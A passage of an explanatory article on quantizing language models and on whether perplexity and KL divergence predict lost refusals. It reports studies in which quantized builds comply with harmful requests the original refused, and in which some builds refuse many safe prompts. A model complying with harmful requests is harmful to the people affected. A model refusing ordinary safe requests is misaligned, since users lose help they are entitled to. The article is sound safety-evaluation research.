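# Perplexity, KL divergence and flip rates as predictors of refusal in quantized language models

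## Quantized models and the scores used to choose between them

Quantization compresses a language model by rounding its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that each takes fewer bits to store. Developers usually release a model at 16 bits per weight. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 takes up about 15 GiB at that precision and 4.6 GiB in a common 4-bit format, according to the *quantize* page in the manual for llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models on personal computers. The quantized version fits on machines that cannot hold the original, and it often runs faster.

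A *build* is one quantized copy of a model, made with a particular method, bit width and tool, and the *original model* is the 16-bit version it came from. A popular model has many builds. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B alone, from different publishers and of very different quality. People choosing among builds want to know how much worse each one is than the original, and they mostly judge this by numerical scores that are quick to compute on ordinary text. The scores' inventors did not set out to test whether a good score also means that the build still refuses harmful requests, such as a request for help making a bomb.

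### Rounding one weight

To round a weight, a tool takes the group of weights it belongs to, finds the largest in absolute value, and lays an evenly spaced grid over the range. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write the rule for N bits as

Q(w) = Δ × Round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where Δ is the distance between two grid points and is the same for the whole group. Suppose the largest weight in the group is −0.80 and N is 4. Then Δ is 0.80 / 8 = 0.10, and the sixteen integers that four bits can hold, −8 to 7, stand for the values from −0.80 to 0.70. A weight of 0.237 comes to 2.37 grid steps. The tool stores the integer 2, and from then on the model computes with 0.20. A neighbouring weight of 0.04 becomes zero.

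Lin and colleagues put the average error at a quarter of a step, here 0.025, because the errors are spread evenly between zero and half a step. A single outlier increases the average error for the whole group. If the largest weight had been −1.60, the step would have doubled for every weight. Tools therefore round weights in small groups, often of 32 or 128, and store a separate Δ for each group. The errors are fixed once the build exists, so every conversation with it uses the same rounded weights.

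### The main formats

Plain rounding works well at 8 bits but loses accuracy at lower bit widths. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) observed this pattern in earlier methods. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to keep the layer's output on a small sample of text as close as possible to the original. Frantar and colleagues used this method to quantize models of about 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits in roughly four hours on one graphics processor.

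AWQ is based on the finding that a small fraction of the weights, 1% or less, matters far more than the rest. These are the weights that multiply the largest incoming signals. AWQ scales them up before rounding and scales the signals down by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged but shrinks the rounding error on these weights by about that factor.

The k-quants are llama.cpp's own formats, stored in GGUF files. They hold weights in super-blocks of 256, divided into smaller blocks that each have their own step, and the steps are also rounded. ikawrakow, the developer who proposed the scheme, expected it to help most at 2 and 3 bits. The names run from Q6_K down to Q2_K, and some end in S, M or L for small, medium or large mixtures, which keep more or fewer of the model's weight matrices at a higher width. The number in the name is only nominal, since Q4_K_M averages 4.89 bits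 per weight and Q2_K averages 3.16. Q8_0, the usual choice when almost no loss is wanted, belongs to an older and simpler family. It stores one 16-bit step for each block of 32 weights, so it takes 8.5 bits per weight instead of 8. Formats whose names begin with IQ go lower still by storing small groups of weights as entries in a fixed table.

Key-value cache quantization rounds the intermediate results, called keys and values, that a model stores while it writes. The model keeps these for every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) to avoid recomputing them. In a long conversation this cache can take up gigabytes, and rounding it to 8, 4 or 2 bits saves much of that memory. The weights don't change. The rounding happens again for each prompt, so its errors depend on what the user typed. A score computed once on a file of weights therefore cannot measure them, and the tester has to run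 the model with the rounded cache switched on.

### Refusal and how to measure it

A *base model*, which has had only the first stage of training, continues whatever text it gets. Developers turn it into an *instruct model* by training it further on written examples of good replies and on people's or other models' preferences between replies. This training includes harmful requests for which the preferred reply declines, and that part is called refusal training. Quantization rounds the same weights that produce the refusals. GPTQ and AWQ both minimise the change in a layer's output on sample text, and neither includes a term for refusal. For AWQ, Lin and colleagues drew the sample from pretraining data to avoid fitting the quantized model to a particular task, so it probably contains very few harmful requests followed by refusals.

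To measure refusal, a tester gives the model a fixed set of harmful prompts and labels each reply as a refusal or compliance. AdvBench is an early set of about 500 blunt instructions. HarmBench is about the same size and came with a trained classifier for the replies. It was designed for comparing attacks on models, so papers that use it often report an *attack success rate*, the share of prompts on which the model complied. SORRY-Bench spreads about 450 requests evenly over about 45 topics, so that a few common topics don't determine the result. A *refusal flip* is a harmful request that the original model refuses but the quantized build complies with.

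A model that declined everything would score perfectly on all of these. XSTest checks for *over-refusal*, which means declining safe prompts. It contains 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

The oldest method of labelling replies searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any reply without one as compliance. Most testers now give the request and the reply to a second language model, the *judge*, and ask it for a label. The choice of method matters for heavily compressed builds, which may produce neither a refusal nor an answer. Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, warns that its smallest builds of Qwen3.8-27B fall into loops and sometimes return nothing. Unlike a careful judge, a phrase search would record each of those replies as a safety failure.

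Measured refusal rates also vary by chance. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts, the standard error of that rate is about 3 percentage points, so a second build that refuses 87 could easily be just as safe. With 450 prompts and the same refusal rate, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points.

### The scores people use

llama.cpp's documentation is the nearest thing to a common standard for people who make builds at home. llama.cpp's *Perplexity* describes the convention: contributors judge the loss from quantization by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a fixed text (lower is better), and the text is the test portion of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The same tool can record the original model's predictions and compare a build with them. It then reports *KL divergence*, which measures how far the build's probabilities for the next token lie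 from the original's, and the percentage of positions at which both models give the highest probability to the same token. Perplexity is a *capability metric*, a score of the build alone, while KL divergence and top-token agreement are *distance metrics*, which score its difference from the original. The documentation lists these results for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, here for formats made without any calibration text:

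| Format | Size (GiB) | Perplexity | KL divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 14.97 | 6.23 | – | – |
| Q8_0 | 7.96 | 6.23 | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
| Q6_K | 6.14 | 6.25 | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
| Q4_K_M | 4.58 | 6.41 | 0.031 | 91.9% |
| Q2_K | 2.96 | 9.75 | 0.445 | 71.1% |

A reader of this table would probably choose Q4_K_M, as many people do. It is under a third of the size of the unquantized model and its perplexity is less than 3% higher, but the most likely next token differs at about one position in twelve.

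Quantizers also use these scores to decide what to release. After publishing a 4-bit build of Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion weights, Unsloth wrote that smaller builds might follow "depending on KLD scores". In its notes on newer builds, Unsloth compares them with other publishers' builds by KL divergence and top-token agreement. It also runs a stricter test on 300 prompts, which checks whether the build and the original write the same 32 tokens when each always picks the likeliest one. At the low end, one build agreed with the original on 77% of single tokens but matched it on only 8% of the 32-token stretches. The prompts come from coding, terminal and mathematics benchmarks, long documents and non-Latin scripts. The listed sources do not include a refusal benchmark.

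ikawrakow and Unsloth disagree about which score to trust. In *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K*, ikawrakow compared formats on the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 using perplexity, because it is convenient and, in his view, closely related to KL divergence. He did not use ordinary benchmarks because, he said, they are usually less sensitive to rounding and "take much longer to evaluate". The differences he was ranking were small, with errors of 2.9%, 1.9% and 1.4% for three formats at about 5.5 bits. Unsloth calls perplexity the wrong measure because gains and losses on different tokens can cancel, and wants KL divergence or harder benchmarks instead. Both want a quantized model as close to the original as possible.

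Research papers also use perplexity and KL divergence to judge quantization methods. Frantar and colleagues described perplexity as "a very stringent accuracy metric", and Lin and colleagues used it to show that their scaling worked. On OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, plain 3-bit rounding raised perplexity on WikiText from 10.86 to 23.54. Doubling the important 1% of weights before rounding reduced it to 11.92, and multiplying them by four gave a slightly worse 12.36. *G2PTQ* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) refines GPTQ by minimising KL divergence directly in the last block of the network, and cites its lower KL divergence as evidence that its builds stay closer to the original. This evidence is weaker because the method minimises that same score, but the paper also reports better task accuracy.

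Many quantizers tune their rounding on a sample of text called the calibration set. If that sample and the test text both come from Wikipedia, the quantized model looks better than it is. Unsloth says it saw this happen. In llama.cpp's own results, calibration on WikiText cuts the KL divergence of Q2_K from 0.445 to about 0.33 with no change in file size, but those results don't show how much of the drop is real improvement and how much comes from calibrating on text similar to the test.

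The convention also suits safety questions poorly because it developed around base models, which have no refusal training to lose. llama.cpp's documentation ties the use of perplexity to these models and warns that further training typically raises perplexity even as people come to prefer the output. Qwen's documentation gives the same WikiText procedure for checking a quantized model, but admits in a footnote that this text is a poor test for instruct models.

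These scores are attractive mostly because they are quick to compute. Perplexity only requires the model to process existing text, which is much faster than generating new text. In llama.cpp's benchmarks, the Q4_K_M build of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 processed 822 tokens a second and generated 72. The WikiText-2 test set is roughly 290,000 tokens long for this model, so one pass takes about six minutes. Generating 450 replies of 300 tokens to a set like SORRY-Bench would take about half an hour, and the judge would still have to read them all. A server that handles many prompts at once narrows the gap. Half an hour is manageable for one build, but it adds up for a quantizer who tries dozens of settings on each new model, and testing for over-refusal takes a second run. KL divergence also requires storing the original model's predictions, which take up 37 GiB for Llama 3 on this text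 but can be reused for every later build.

### What a predictor of refusal would have to do

The argument for judging safety by these scores is that a quantized build that makes nearly the same next-token predictions as the original everywhere should also refuse what the original refuses. This is sound when the two models are identical, but deployed builds always differ somewhat from the original. Whether a small difference is strong enough evidence depends on the conclusion one wants to draw.

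Nikolić and colleagues tested how well KL divergence predicts general ability by comparing it with scores in coding, mathematics, tool use and other skills. Across 28 builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, higher divergence went with lower scores, at a rank correlation of −0.72 (−1 would be a perfect inverse order). Among the 17 builds closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00. For 41 builds of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model, it was −0.86 overall and −0.24 among the closest 16, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. They advise using scores such as KL divergence only to rule out damaged builds. With so few builds near the original, they cannot show that the true correlation there is zero, and their company, ByteShape, publishes its own builds. They ran no safety tests, but their distinctions still apply to refusal and provide three separate questions to ask about any score.

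One use of a score is *ranking* builds by how often they refuse harmful requests. If three builds refuse 95, 90 and 70 of 100 such requests, the score must put them in that order. Someone who has several acceptable builds and wants the safest needs a score that can do this.

*Screening* requires less of a score than ranking does, because the order of the builds doesn't matter. A rule such as "reject any build with a KL divergence above 0.05" works as a screen if it rejects every build that has lost much of its refusal. It can also reject some sound builds, since that only wastes a file or means somebody has to run a proper safety test, but it must pass others to be useful. The cut-off also has to hold on models other than the one used to choose it. KL divergence stopped ranking quality below 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral, and Nikolić and colleagues decline to offer either figure as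 a general rule.

A score may also not reflect the *direction* of a change in refusals. Two quantized builds may each treat 10 of 100 harmful requests differently from the original model. One might comply with ten that the original refused, while the other refuses ten that the original answered. If both builds get the same score, a user can't tell from it which one complies with more harmful requests.

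## Perplexity, and refusal loss while it stays flat

To compute perplexity, the tester feeds a fixed text into the model token by token. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the tester keeps only the probability of the token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens,

NLL = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1)), and perplexity = exp(NLL)

The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is averaged over tokens and measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A model that spread its probability evenly over k tokens at every position would have a perplexity of k. llama.cpp's perplexity figure for the 16-bit Llama 3 is 6.23, which corresponds to an NLL of 1.83 nats. On average, the model is therefore about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

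### What the average leaves out

Unsloth objects that changes in token probabilities can cancel out in perplexity. For example, the original model might give the two tokens of a text probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10. Their negative logarithms are 0.693 and 2.303, which average 1.498, so the perplexity is 4.47. If quantization raises the first log-probability by 0.2 nats and lowers the second by 0.2 nats, the probabilities become 0.61 and 0.082, and the negative logarithms become 0.493 and 2.503. The mean is still 1.498 and the perplexity is still 4.47, although both predictions have changed.

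The formula also leaves out the probability of every token that does not appear in the text. At the second position, about 90% of the probability lies on other tokens, and rounding could redistribute all of it among them without changing the score.

Averaging also dilutes large changes in individual tokens' probabilities. A 3% rise in perplexity means that the average loss per token rose by about 0.03 nats. This could happen because every token's log-probability fell by 0.03 nats, which hardly anyone would notice, or because 99 tokens in 100 stayed the same and the log-probability of the hundredth fell by 3 nats, cutting its probability to about a twentieth of what it was.

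For refusal, the choice of text matters as much as the averaging. Wikipedia articles almost never contain a user's harmful request followed by an assistant's refusal, so perplexity on WikiText cannot measure refusal directly. It can detect a loss of refusal only if the same rounding error also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary prose.

### Rounding can improve perplexity

Rounding can damage a model without raising its perplexity. If training had minimised the NLL on exactly the test text, every small change to the weights would raise it. But developers train on a much broader mixture, and then train instruct models further. For such a model, some small changes to the weights lower the NLL on Wikipedia, and rounding can happen to produce one.

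Overconfidence is one possible cause of this. If rounding makes the model's predictions slightly less confident, the probability of an expected token may fall from 0.90 to 0.85, which raises the loss on that token by 0.06 nats. The probability of an unexpected token may rise from 0.01 to 0.02, which lowers the loss by 0.69 nats. On a text where the model is often overconfident, the decreases can outweigh the increases.

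Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, found an improvement of this kind and compared it with changes inside the model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a long list. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern. Duan applied a published autoencoder for the middle of Google's Gemma-2-2B, unchanged, to the original model and to simple round-to-nearest builds. Each model processed the same 500,000 tokens, and a feature "survived" if its activity in the original and quantized models had a correlation above 0.9.

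He also measured perplexity on WikiText-2 in two ways. The chunked protocol cuts the text into separate blocks of 256 tokens, so the model starts each block with no context. The sliding protocol uses overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens and scores only the new tokens in each one.

| Bits per weight | Perplexity change, chunked | Perplexity change, sliding | Features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | +0.8% | 99.1% |
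| 7 | −5.6% | −6.5% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | −3.5% | 51.3% |

At 6 bits, whether the build looks better or worse than the original depends on the protocol. About half of the active features had drifted by then, but Duan found none with a correlation below 0.5, so they were still recognisable. The improvement at 7 bits was repeatable, with perplexity falling by 6.3% to 6.7% in each of five different samples of the text. Duan suggests that rounding may act as a mild regulariser, a disturbance that reduces overfitting, but says he has not established the mechanism.

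The high baseline is a reason for caution. The unquantized Gemma-2-2B had a perplexity of 458.5 under the chunked protocol and 46.4 under the sliding one, and Duan warns against comparing these with benchmark figures. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, report 8.73 for the same model on the same text. They start every window with a beginning-of-text marker, which may explain part of the gap because Gemma models are sensitive to it. A model with a perplexity of 46 on Wikipedia is predicting the text far worse than it can, which leaves more room for rounding to lower perplexity by accident. In Duan's other model, the tiny Pythia-70M, perplexity rose at every width, by 1%, 2%, 15%, 71% and 371% as the weights went from 8 bits to 4.

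Duan did not measure refusal, and he leaves open whether blurred features change what a model does. His result does show that a small change in perplexity, in either direction, depends partly on how the tester split the text, so two scores are comparable only when the text, the window length and the handling of markers all match. When only the amount of text differs, the ratio to the original model's score changes less than the score itself. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured Qwen3-4B on 40 windows and on the full test set. The original scored 7.35 and 7.90, and one quantized version scored 11.0 and 11.8, a rise of about 50% in both cases.

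### Good at order, poor at size

Sathyanarayanan and Xu studied the quantization of *activations*, the values that pass between layers while a model runs. They rounded the input of every linear layer to 4 bits in four models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights. In most settings, they first rotated the values, multiplying them by a matrix that spreads a few very large values evenly over the rest. They then asked the models 2,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, to be answered from memory.

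Within each model, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more correct answers in 33 of 34 pairs. Perplexity was a poorer guide to the size of the loss. At the settings chosen as best on perplexity, or with an improved rotation on Qwen3-4B, perplexity rose by 6% to 16% while accuracy fell by 10% to 23% of its original value. For Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity rose 7%, from 7.81 to 8.36, while the share of correct answers on TriviaQA fell by about a tenth, from 56.2% to 50.3%.

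Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding error in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of the same power. Perplexity was 8.84 with the real error and 8.94 with the noise. Of the 777 questions that the original model answered correctly, it missed 227 with the real error and 506 with the noise. Perplexity ranked the two correctly, but the gap of 0.1 was too small to suggest that the noise caused more than twice as many losses.

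The lost answers were mostly rare facts. In three of the four models, the best 4-bit setting lost roughly half of the correct answers that no other model in the study gave, and under a tenth of those that all the others gave. Running text consists mostly of common patterns, so the average barely reflects such losses. Refusals of harmful requests are also rare in running text, so perplexity could understate their loss too. However, Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested no harmful prompts, and refusal differs from a rare fact because developers train it deliberately and over many examples.

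The ordering held while the rounding error behaved like random noise, but it became less reliable without rotation, when most small values rounded to zero. On Qwen3-1.7B, an unrotated 6-bit version with a perplexity of 14.98 lost 23 points of TriviaQA accuracy, while a rotated 4-bit version with a perplexity of 14.19 lost 12 points.

### Perplexity and refusals on the same models

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) measured both perplexity and refusal in eleven instruct models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the key-value cache, to between 8 and 2 bits. They simulated the lower-precision cache by rounding each key and value and converting it straight back to 16 bits, with a separate rounding grid for each token position in each layer.

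The study used 1,894 prompts from five sets: AdvBench (520), a subset of HarmBench (320), XSTest (450), a set written for the study (63), and instruction-following tasks unrelated to safety (541). The models answered without a system prompt, always choosing the most likely next token, and generated at most 256 tokens per response. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to recognise refusals, classified the responses.

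Xu and colleagues divide the number of refusal flips by the number of prompts that the original model refused. They call this share ConditionalFlip, and the tables below list it under "refusals lost".

Perplexity is measured on WikiText-103, a larger collection from the same source as WikiText-2. The table below combines the paper's perplexity and AdvBench results for three models. The paper does not list the refusals gained, but they can be calculated from its refusal rates.

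| Model and cache width | Perplexity, original → quantized | Refusals out of 520, original → quantized | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 8 bits | 5.22 → 5.22 | 328 → 329 | 9 (2.7%) | 10 |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 5.22 → 5.37 | 328 → 322 | 50 (15.2%) | 44 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 8 bits | 6.43 → 6.43 | 484 → 483 | 1 (0.2%) | 0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 6.43 → 30.96 | 484 → 501 | 8 (1.7%) | 25 |
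| Qwen-2.5-7B, 8 bits | 6.52 → 6.90 | 515 → 515 | 1 (0.2%) | 1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 6.52 → 44,985 | 515 → 52 | 465 (90.3%) | 2 |

Someone who monitored only perplexity would have accepted Mistral-7B at 4 bits, where perplexity was 1.03 times the baseline, and missed the loss of 50 refusals. They would also have rejected LLaMA-3.1-8B at 3 bits, where perplexity was nearly five times the baseline, although the model had kept 98% of its refusals. Perplexity did correctly signal a problem in Qwen-2.5-7B, where perplexity and refusal both worsened sharply. The first signs came at 6 bits, where perplexity reached 1,803. The paper's text describes this as a 1,803-fold rise, but its table gives 1,803 as the perplexity itself, about 277 times the baseline.

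### How much Mistral-7B lost

The 15.2% figure counts only refusals that turned into compliance. Mistral-7B also began to refuse 44 prompts that the original had answered, so its refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%. That drop is smaller than the standard error of about 2 points for a set of this size, and a tester who compared only the two AdvBench rates would have concluded that nothing had changed. At 4 bits, Mixtral-8x7B lost 40 refusals and gained 40, so its rate stayed at 72.7%.

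In the activation study, lost answers outnumbered gained ones by about three to one at the best settings, as expected when a model loses knowledge. Mistral-7B's changes in refusal look more like close decisions going either way. The original model refused under two thirds of AdvBench, which most of the other models refused almost entirely, so it was probably undecided on many of these prompts. A safety system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, made a large difference. With one, Mistral-7B lost 0.6% of its refusals under the 4-bit cache.

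The 8-bit results give a baseline for how much refusals change when quantization barely affects perplexity. Perplexity at 8 bits was within 0.01 of the original for ten of the eleven models, yet Mistral-7B lost 2.7% of its AdvBench refusals and Mixtral-8x7B lost 3.2%. On HarmBench, where the models refused fewer prompts before quantization, the 8-bit losses ranged from 0.5% to 10%. Mistral-7B's AdvBench loss at 4 bits was clearly larger than its 2.7% loss at 8 bits, since the paper's 95% confidence interval for the 4-bit loss is 11.8% to 19.5%. Its 4-bit loss also varied with the prompts, from 20.2% on HarmBench to 4.1% on the unsafe half of XSTest.

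Some losses of 1% or 2% may come from replies mislabelled by the judge, WildGuard. It agreed with human labels on 188 of 200 replies and with a second classifier, Llama-Guard-3, on 186 of another 200. Its errors were equally common in both directions. Xu and colleagues report that replacing its labels with the human ones moved Mistral-7B's figure from 15.2% to 15.5%, but the 200 human labels were spread over four models, so they could correct only part of the data behind that figure.

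Whether perplexity missed a safety problem here depends on what the user needs. For someone who cares about the total number of harmful requests a deployed model will answer, losing 50 refusals and gaining 44 is close to no change. But a developer who tested the original model on a list of dangerous requests and assumes the quantized build will refuse the same ones would be wrong about one refusal in seven.

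### How false the false alarm was

At 3 bits, LLaMA-3.1-8B had five times the original's perplexity but refused more AdvBench prompts, 96.3% against 93.1%. The rise in perplexity was a false alarm only about whether the model had become more willing to answer AdvBench prompts, and it still reflected damage elsewhere. The quantized model refused 30.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 7.6%. On HarmBench, it no longer refused 12% of the prompts the original had refused, even though its overall refusal rate rose from 65.3% to 76.6%.

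Some of the extra refusals may be garbled text, which the human labellers were told to count as refusal. A model with a perplexity of 31 on Wikipedia may well produce such text, and the paper does not separate it from clear refusals.

Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits is a more extreme case of the same problem. Its perplexity is 44,985, not far below the 150,000 or so that random guessing would give with its vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. A model this damaged should hardly be able to write instructions for anything. Yet the human labellers, who counted nonsense as refusal, put its refusal loss at 90.5%. On XSTest, the judge recorded it refusing 97.2% of the safe prompts while losing 60.4% of its refusals on the unsafe ones. These results are hard to reconcile. Rounding may have damaged the model's prediction of long Wikipedia passages much more than its short replies, or the labels may mean little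 for such damaged replies.

Researchers encountered the problem of scoring broken text before anyone tested refusal under cache quantization. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, compressed Llama-2 and Tülu-2, a version of Llama-2 trained further on instructions, and scored their output for toxicity and bias. They used three quantization methods at 8 or 4 bits and four kinds of pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them. Quantization mostly preserved the toxicity and bias scores, while heavily pruned models appeared to become safer. In one case the toxicity score fell almost to zero because the model's output was no longer language, so the classifiers found nothing offensive in it. On multiple-choice questions that test for stereotypes, where incoherent text cannot pass as harmless, the same models' bias mostly stayed level or grew.

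*Beyond Perplexity* argued that compression methods should do more than keep perplexity from rising, which was what developers mostly aimed for at the time. Perplexity was still useful in its results, because it rose sharply for the pruned models whose toxicity scores looked excellent, a sign that those scores should not be trusted. The paper did not test refusal, and its finding that quantization did little harm comes from methods that kept perplexity close to the original.

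### Eleven models at 4 bits

The three models were chosen because their perplexity and refusal results diverge, so they cannot show how often this happens. The paper's tables cover all eleven models at 4 bits, which makes a fairer test. The rows are ordered from the smallest rise in perplexity to the largest.

| Model, 4-bit cache | Perplexity rise | AdvBench refusals lost | Refusal rate, original → quantized |
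|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.6% | 0.2% | 99.0% → 98.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.3% | 0.0% | 98.1% → 98.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 2.8% | 5.4% | 91.9% → 88.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9% | 15.2% | 63.1% → 61.9% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 3.1% | 1.8% | 94.8% → 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 9.3% | 3.7% | 93.8% → 91.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 10.2% | 0.2% | 98.8% → 99.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.3% | 10.6% | 72.7% → 72.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.7% | 0.8% | 93.1% → 94.4% |
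| Phi-3.5-mini | 19.1% | 4.8% | 96.9% → 93.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | about 6,900-fold | 90.3% | 99.0% → 10.0% |

Perplexity was a poor way to rank different models by the refusals they lost. The rank correlation between the two middle columns is about 0.45, and under 0.3 without the collapsed Qwen-2.5-7B. With ten models, a correlation that weak is indistinguishable from chance. The 3-bit results are just as scattered. Perplexity rose nearly fivefold for both LLaMA-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, but LLaMA lost 1.7% of its refusals and Phi lost 43.7%.

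Within a single model, however, perplexity and refusals lost both rose or stayed level as the cache went from 8 bits to 4, 3 and 2, for ten of the eleven models. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B, which had already collapsed. The pattern matches what Sathyanarayanan and Xu found for factual knowledge, but it is an easy test, because the number of bits alone would give the same order.

As a screen for falls in refusal rate, perplexity did better than the paper's headline suggests. Among the 8-bit and 4-bit versions whose perplexity rose by less than 10%, none had its refusal rate fall by more than about 5 points on AdvBench or HarmBench. The same cut-off fails for individual refusals, because it admits Mistral-7B, which lost 15.2% of them. A 2.5% cut-off would exclude that model and admit only Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B, which kept almost all their refusals. But it would also reject LLaMA-3.1-8B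 and Qwen-2.5-72B, which each lost less than 1%. It is also easy to find a suitable cut-off after seeing the results.

Knowing the number of bits doesn't replace measuring refusals either. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, Xu and colleagues switched the cache of Qwen-2.5-7B to two 8-bit floating-point formats and ran 100 AdvBench prompts. The original model refused 99. It lost 7 of those refusals with one format and 30 with the other, compared with 0.2% under the simulated 8-bit rounding. Floating-point formats use some of their bits for an exponent, which leaves fewer for precision. The sample was small and this was the most fragile of the smaller models, so the result shows that refusals can be lost at a nominal 8 bits in a real serving program, but not how common that is.

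The rounding method mattered as much. KIVI, a published cache quantizer, gives each channel of the keys its own grid. With KIVI at 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 13.8% of its AdvBench refusals, against 90.3% with the simpler scheme, even though KIVI's average squared rounding error was larger (0.78 against 0.59). An average over the whole cache was a poor predictor of refusal loss here, as an average over a whole text was for Mistral-7B. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, an abstract about the same experiments, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou attribute such cases to the few internal channels that carry refusal.

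## KL divergence from the original model

Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that actually comes next in a text. KL divergence uses the probabilities of the whole vocabulary and compares the build's with the original model's. At one position, let p(i) be the probability that the original gives to token i, and q(i) the probability that the build gives to it. Then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i) / q(i))

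where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The tester feeds both models the same text, computes this number at each position and reports the mean, in nats.

Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the quantized build gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The three terms are 0.108, −0.081 and 0, so the KL divergence at this position is 0.027 nats. Individual terms can be negative, but the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

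The order of p and q matters because the formula weights each log-ratio by the original's probability. If the original gives a token 1% and the build gives it 0.01%, the position scores about 0.036 nats. If the original gives it 0.01% and the build gives it 1%, the score is about 0.0095. The standard direction therefore scores dropping a token nearly four times as high as adding one of the same size. This makes it less suited to predicting refusal, where the worry is that a build will start to give some probability to a compliant reply that the original practically never wrote.

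Kong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *A KL Lens on Quantization*, found that the direction of KL divergence can matter a great deal. They quantized one layer at a time to 8 bits in state-space models, an alternative to the usual transformer design, and in hybrids of the two, then ranked the layers by how much perplexity rose. One direction of KL divergence gave a similar ranking (an average Kendall correlation of 0.79, where 1 means the same order), while the other gave a weak negative correlation of about −0.14. They say the better direction penalises probability that the build puts on tokens that are unlikely under the original. That describes the reverse of the formula above, but their derivation uses the formula as written, so the experiment and the derivation may support different directions.

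### How KL relates to perplexity

If the original model had written the test text, KL divergence would equal the expected rise in negative log-likelihood (NLL). At a given position, the build's expected NLL is −Σ p ln q and the original's is −Σ p ln p, and the difference between them is the KL divergence. Kong and colleagues express this as perplexity(build) = perplexity(original) × exp(KL), so a KL divergence of 0.03 nats would raise perplexity by about 3%.

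Let r(i) be the probability that Wikipedia's authors choose token i, which differs from the original model's probability p(i). The change in NLL is Σ r ln(p/q), which has the same log-ratios as KL divergence but different weights. If the text favours tokens whose probability rose, the sum is negative and perplexity improves. KL divergence cannot be negative, because its weights are the same p that appears in the numerator. Since ln x ≤ x − 1, −KL = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0.

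Perplexity can fall even when a quantized build's predictions differ from the original model's. In a two-token example, the original gives each token a probability of 0.5, the build gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and the first token comes next 80% of the time in the text. The build's NLL is 0.592 against the original's 0.693, so perplexity falls from 2.00 to 1.81. The KL divergence is 0.020. On text sampled from the original, the build's NLL would be higher than the original's by that amount on average.

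Kong and colleagues add in a footnote that the formulas stay the same if p stands for the test text's distribution. That is correct, but the KL divergence then measures how far the quantized model is from the text, not from the original model.

In llama.cpp's figures for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the rise in log perplexity is close to the KL divergence, at 0.028 against 0.031 nats for Q4_K_M and 0.448 against 0.445 for Q2_K. This is expected if the original model predicts Wikipedia about as well as its own confidence suggests. The two measures can also differ, as they did when Liu and colleagues made a 4-bit build of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-weight model. Perplexity fell from 4.70 to 4.55, although KL divergence was 0.096. On text generated by the original model, a divergence of that size would have raised perplexity to about 5.17. Accuracy on question-answering sets slipped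 slightly, from 78.28% to 77.95%, so KL divergence correctly reflected a change in the model that the fall in perplexity wrongly suggested was an improvement.

### What a small KL divergence guarantees

KL divergence also limits how much any behaviour of the model can change, including refusal. The limit follows in three steps.

The tester first needs the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete replies. A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so this divergence is the sum of the per-token KL divergences, averaged over replies sampled from the original model. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves this result, the chain rule, for language models.

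*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions, which equals the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL / 2), with KL measured in nats.

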